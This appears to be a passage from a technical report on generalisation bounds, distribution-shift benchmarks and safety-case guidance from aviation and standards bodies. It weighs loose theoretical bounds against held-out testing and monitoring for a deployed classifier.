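| Best sharpness measure (how much small changes in the weights raise the loss) | 0.13 | 0.08–0.19 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.18 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Random choice | 0.39 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.44 | 0.30–0.57 |

The top two intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that a theoretical measure beats ordinary validation accuracy. A model that does badly on both kinds of image can also have a small gap, so a small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

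Methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled deployment data don't do reliably better. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ten such methods to rank 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. On one set of artificially corrupted images, nine of the ten had a rank correlation with true accuracy above 0.7. None did on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On chest X-rays of the worst-served patient group, only one did, and six had negative correlations. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident about some groups. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate blond hair with women misclassifies blond men with high confidence.

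All these studies test rankings, but the company needs an upper limit on error that holds. *ODD* (2025) tested two methods of estimating such a limit under shift and counted how often the true error exceeded it. Both methods stayed within the allowed failure probability for most values of δ, though one exceeded it for a few. *ODD* also notes that classical divergence-based bounds are usually hard to turn into estimates of deployment error because the divergence is hard to estimate.

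### Safety cases and official guidance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI discusses oversight methods with proofs that a model's answers are honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. It asks how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment and how to limit what a system can do in the remaining cases. A 2025 safety case sketch by Marie Buhl and colleagues covers both points with explicit premises that the system does not become much less honest in use and that the setting tolerates some errors.

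Aviation guidance asks for bounds by name. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes the objective that applicants "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" in its concept paper on machine learning. Its example for n training cases and a class of VC dimension d is

gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

With ten training cases per unit of d, this gives about 55 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 11,000 cases per unit. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it suggests using bounds from a large separate test set.

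The concept paper also requires the data behind the bound to be "independently sampled from the input space" according to the right distribution. To check this, applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, but EASA warns that such checks may be too shallow for images. If an applicant moves an approved model to another airport, the objective on bounds applies again, which is consistent with a bound applying to only one distribution.

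The paper's check on the test set is weaker because it only requires that the test set share no data point with the training set. Two frames from the same landing are different data points but still depend on each other. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

The certifier TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) bases its audits on a statistically defined area of application, minimum performance that depends on risk, and tests on independently sampled data. An auditor with these requirements could ask for most of the company's assumption report, since the 4.6% limit means little until someone defines which cases it covers.

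The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators state a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The company's fixed classifier has an error rate of exactly 2% on its 10,000 logged cases. The margin and all the assumptions in the report are needed only to extend that figure to other cases.

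None of these documents gives a method for predicting how much the distribution will shift. The National Academies say it is an open research question whether analysing the task can bound the shift. They also conclude that general performance metrics aren't usually enough to evaluate safety, and that research and standards offer little on evaluating systems already in operation.

### Loose bounds or direct tests

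Some researchers defend loose bounds by arguing that their constants are far from the best possible and that they are meant to show which factors matter. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the "standard retort". It has some support, since most measures predicted the effect of more training data and one PAC-Bayes bound ranked datasets by difficulty. The company's calculations support it too. Hoeffding's bound for Markov chains is loose, but it shows that a longer memory makes the log less informative, and its derivation shows that the company had assumed a value for λ.

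Others prefer to rely on tests and monitoring. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that many published bounds get even the direction of an effect wrong, and that some grow with the size of the training set while the true gap shrinks. A test on held-out cases gives a much more precise estimate. EASA's fallback to test-set bounds supports this view.

The second group has the better argument about which number to use for a finished model. A bound computed from training data is rarely as informative as a test on a few thousand fresh cases. But turning a test result into a limit on future errors requires a generalisation bound, with the assumptions described above. A test result also helps little with choices made before a model exists. Dziugaite and colleagues call the test-set bound "essentially silent" as a theory, because it is tied to one set of weights and one distribution.

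Testing can also miss what matters in use. Researchers at Princeton University evaluated 14 leading AI models on twelve measures of reliability in more than 500 benchmark runs, and concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They call their findings preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between performance on benchmarks and in deployment.

Monitoring can reveal such a gap, but only after failures have occurred. That may be acceptable for a misread invoice that a customer can correct. For a failure that nobody can undo, the company needs a safeguard that works even when the classifier is wrong, such as human approval before the action takes effect.
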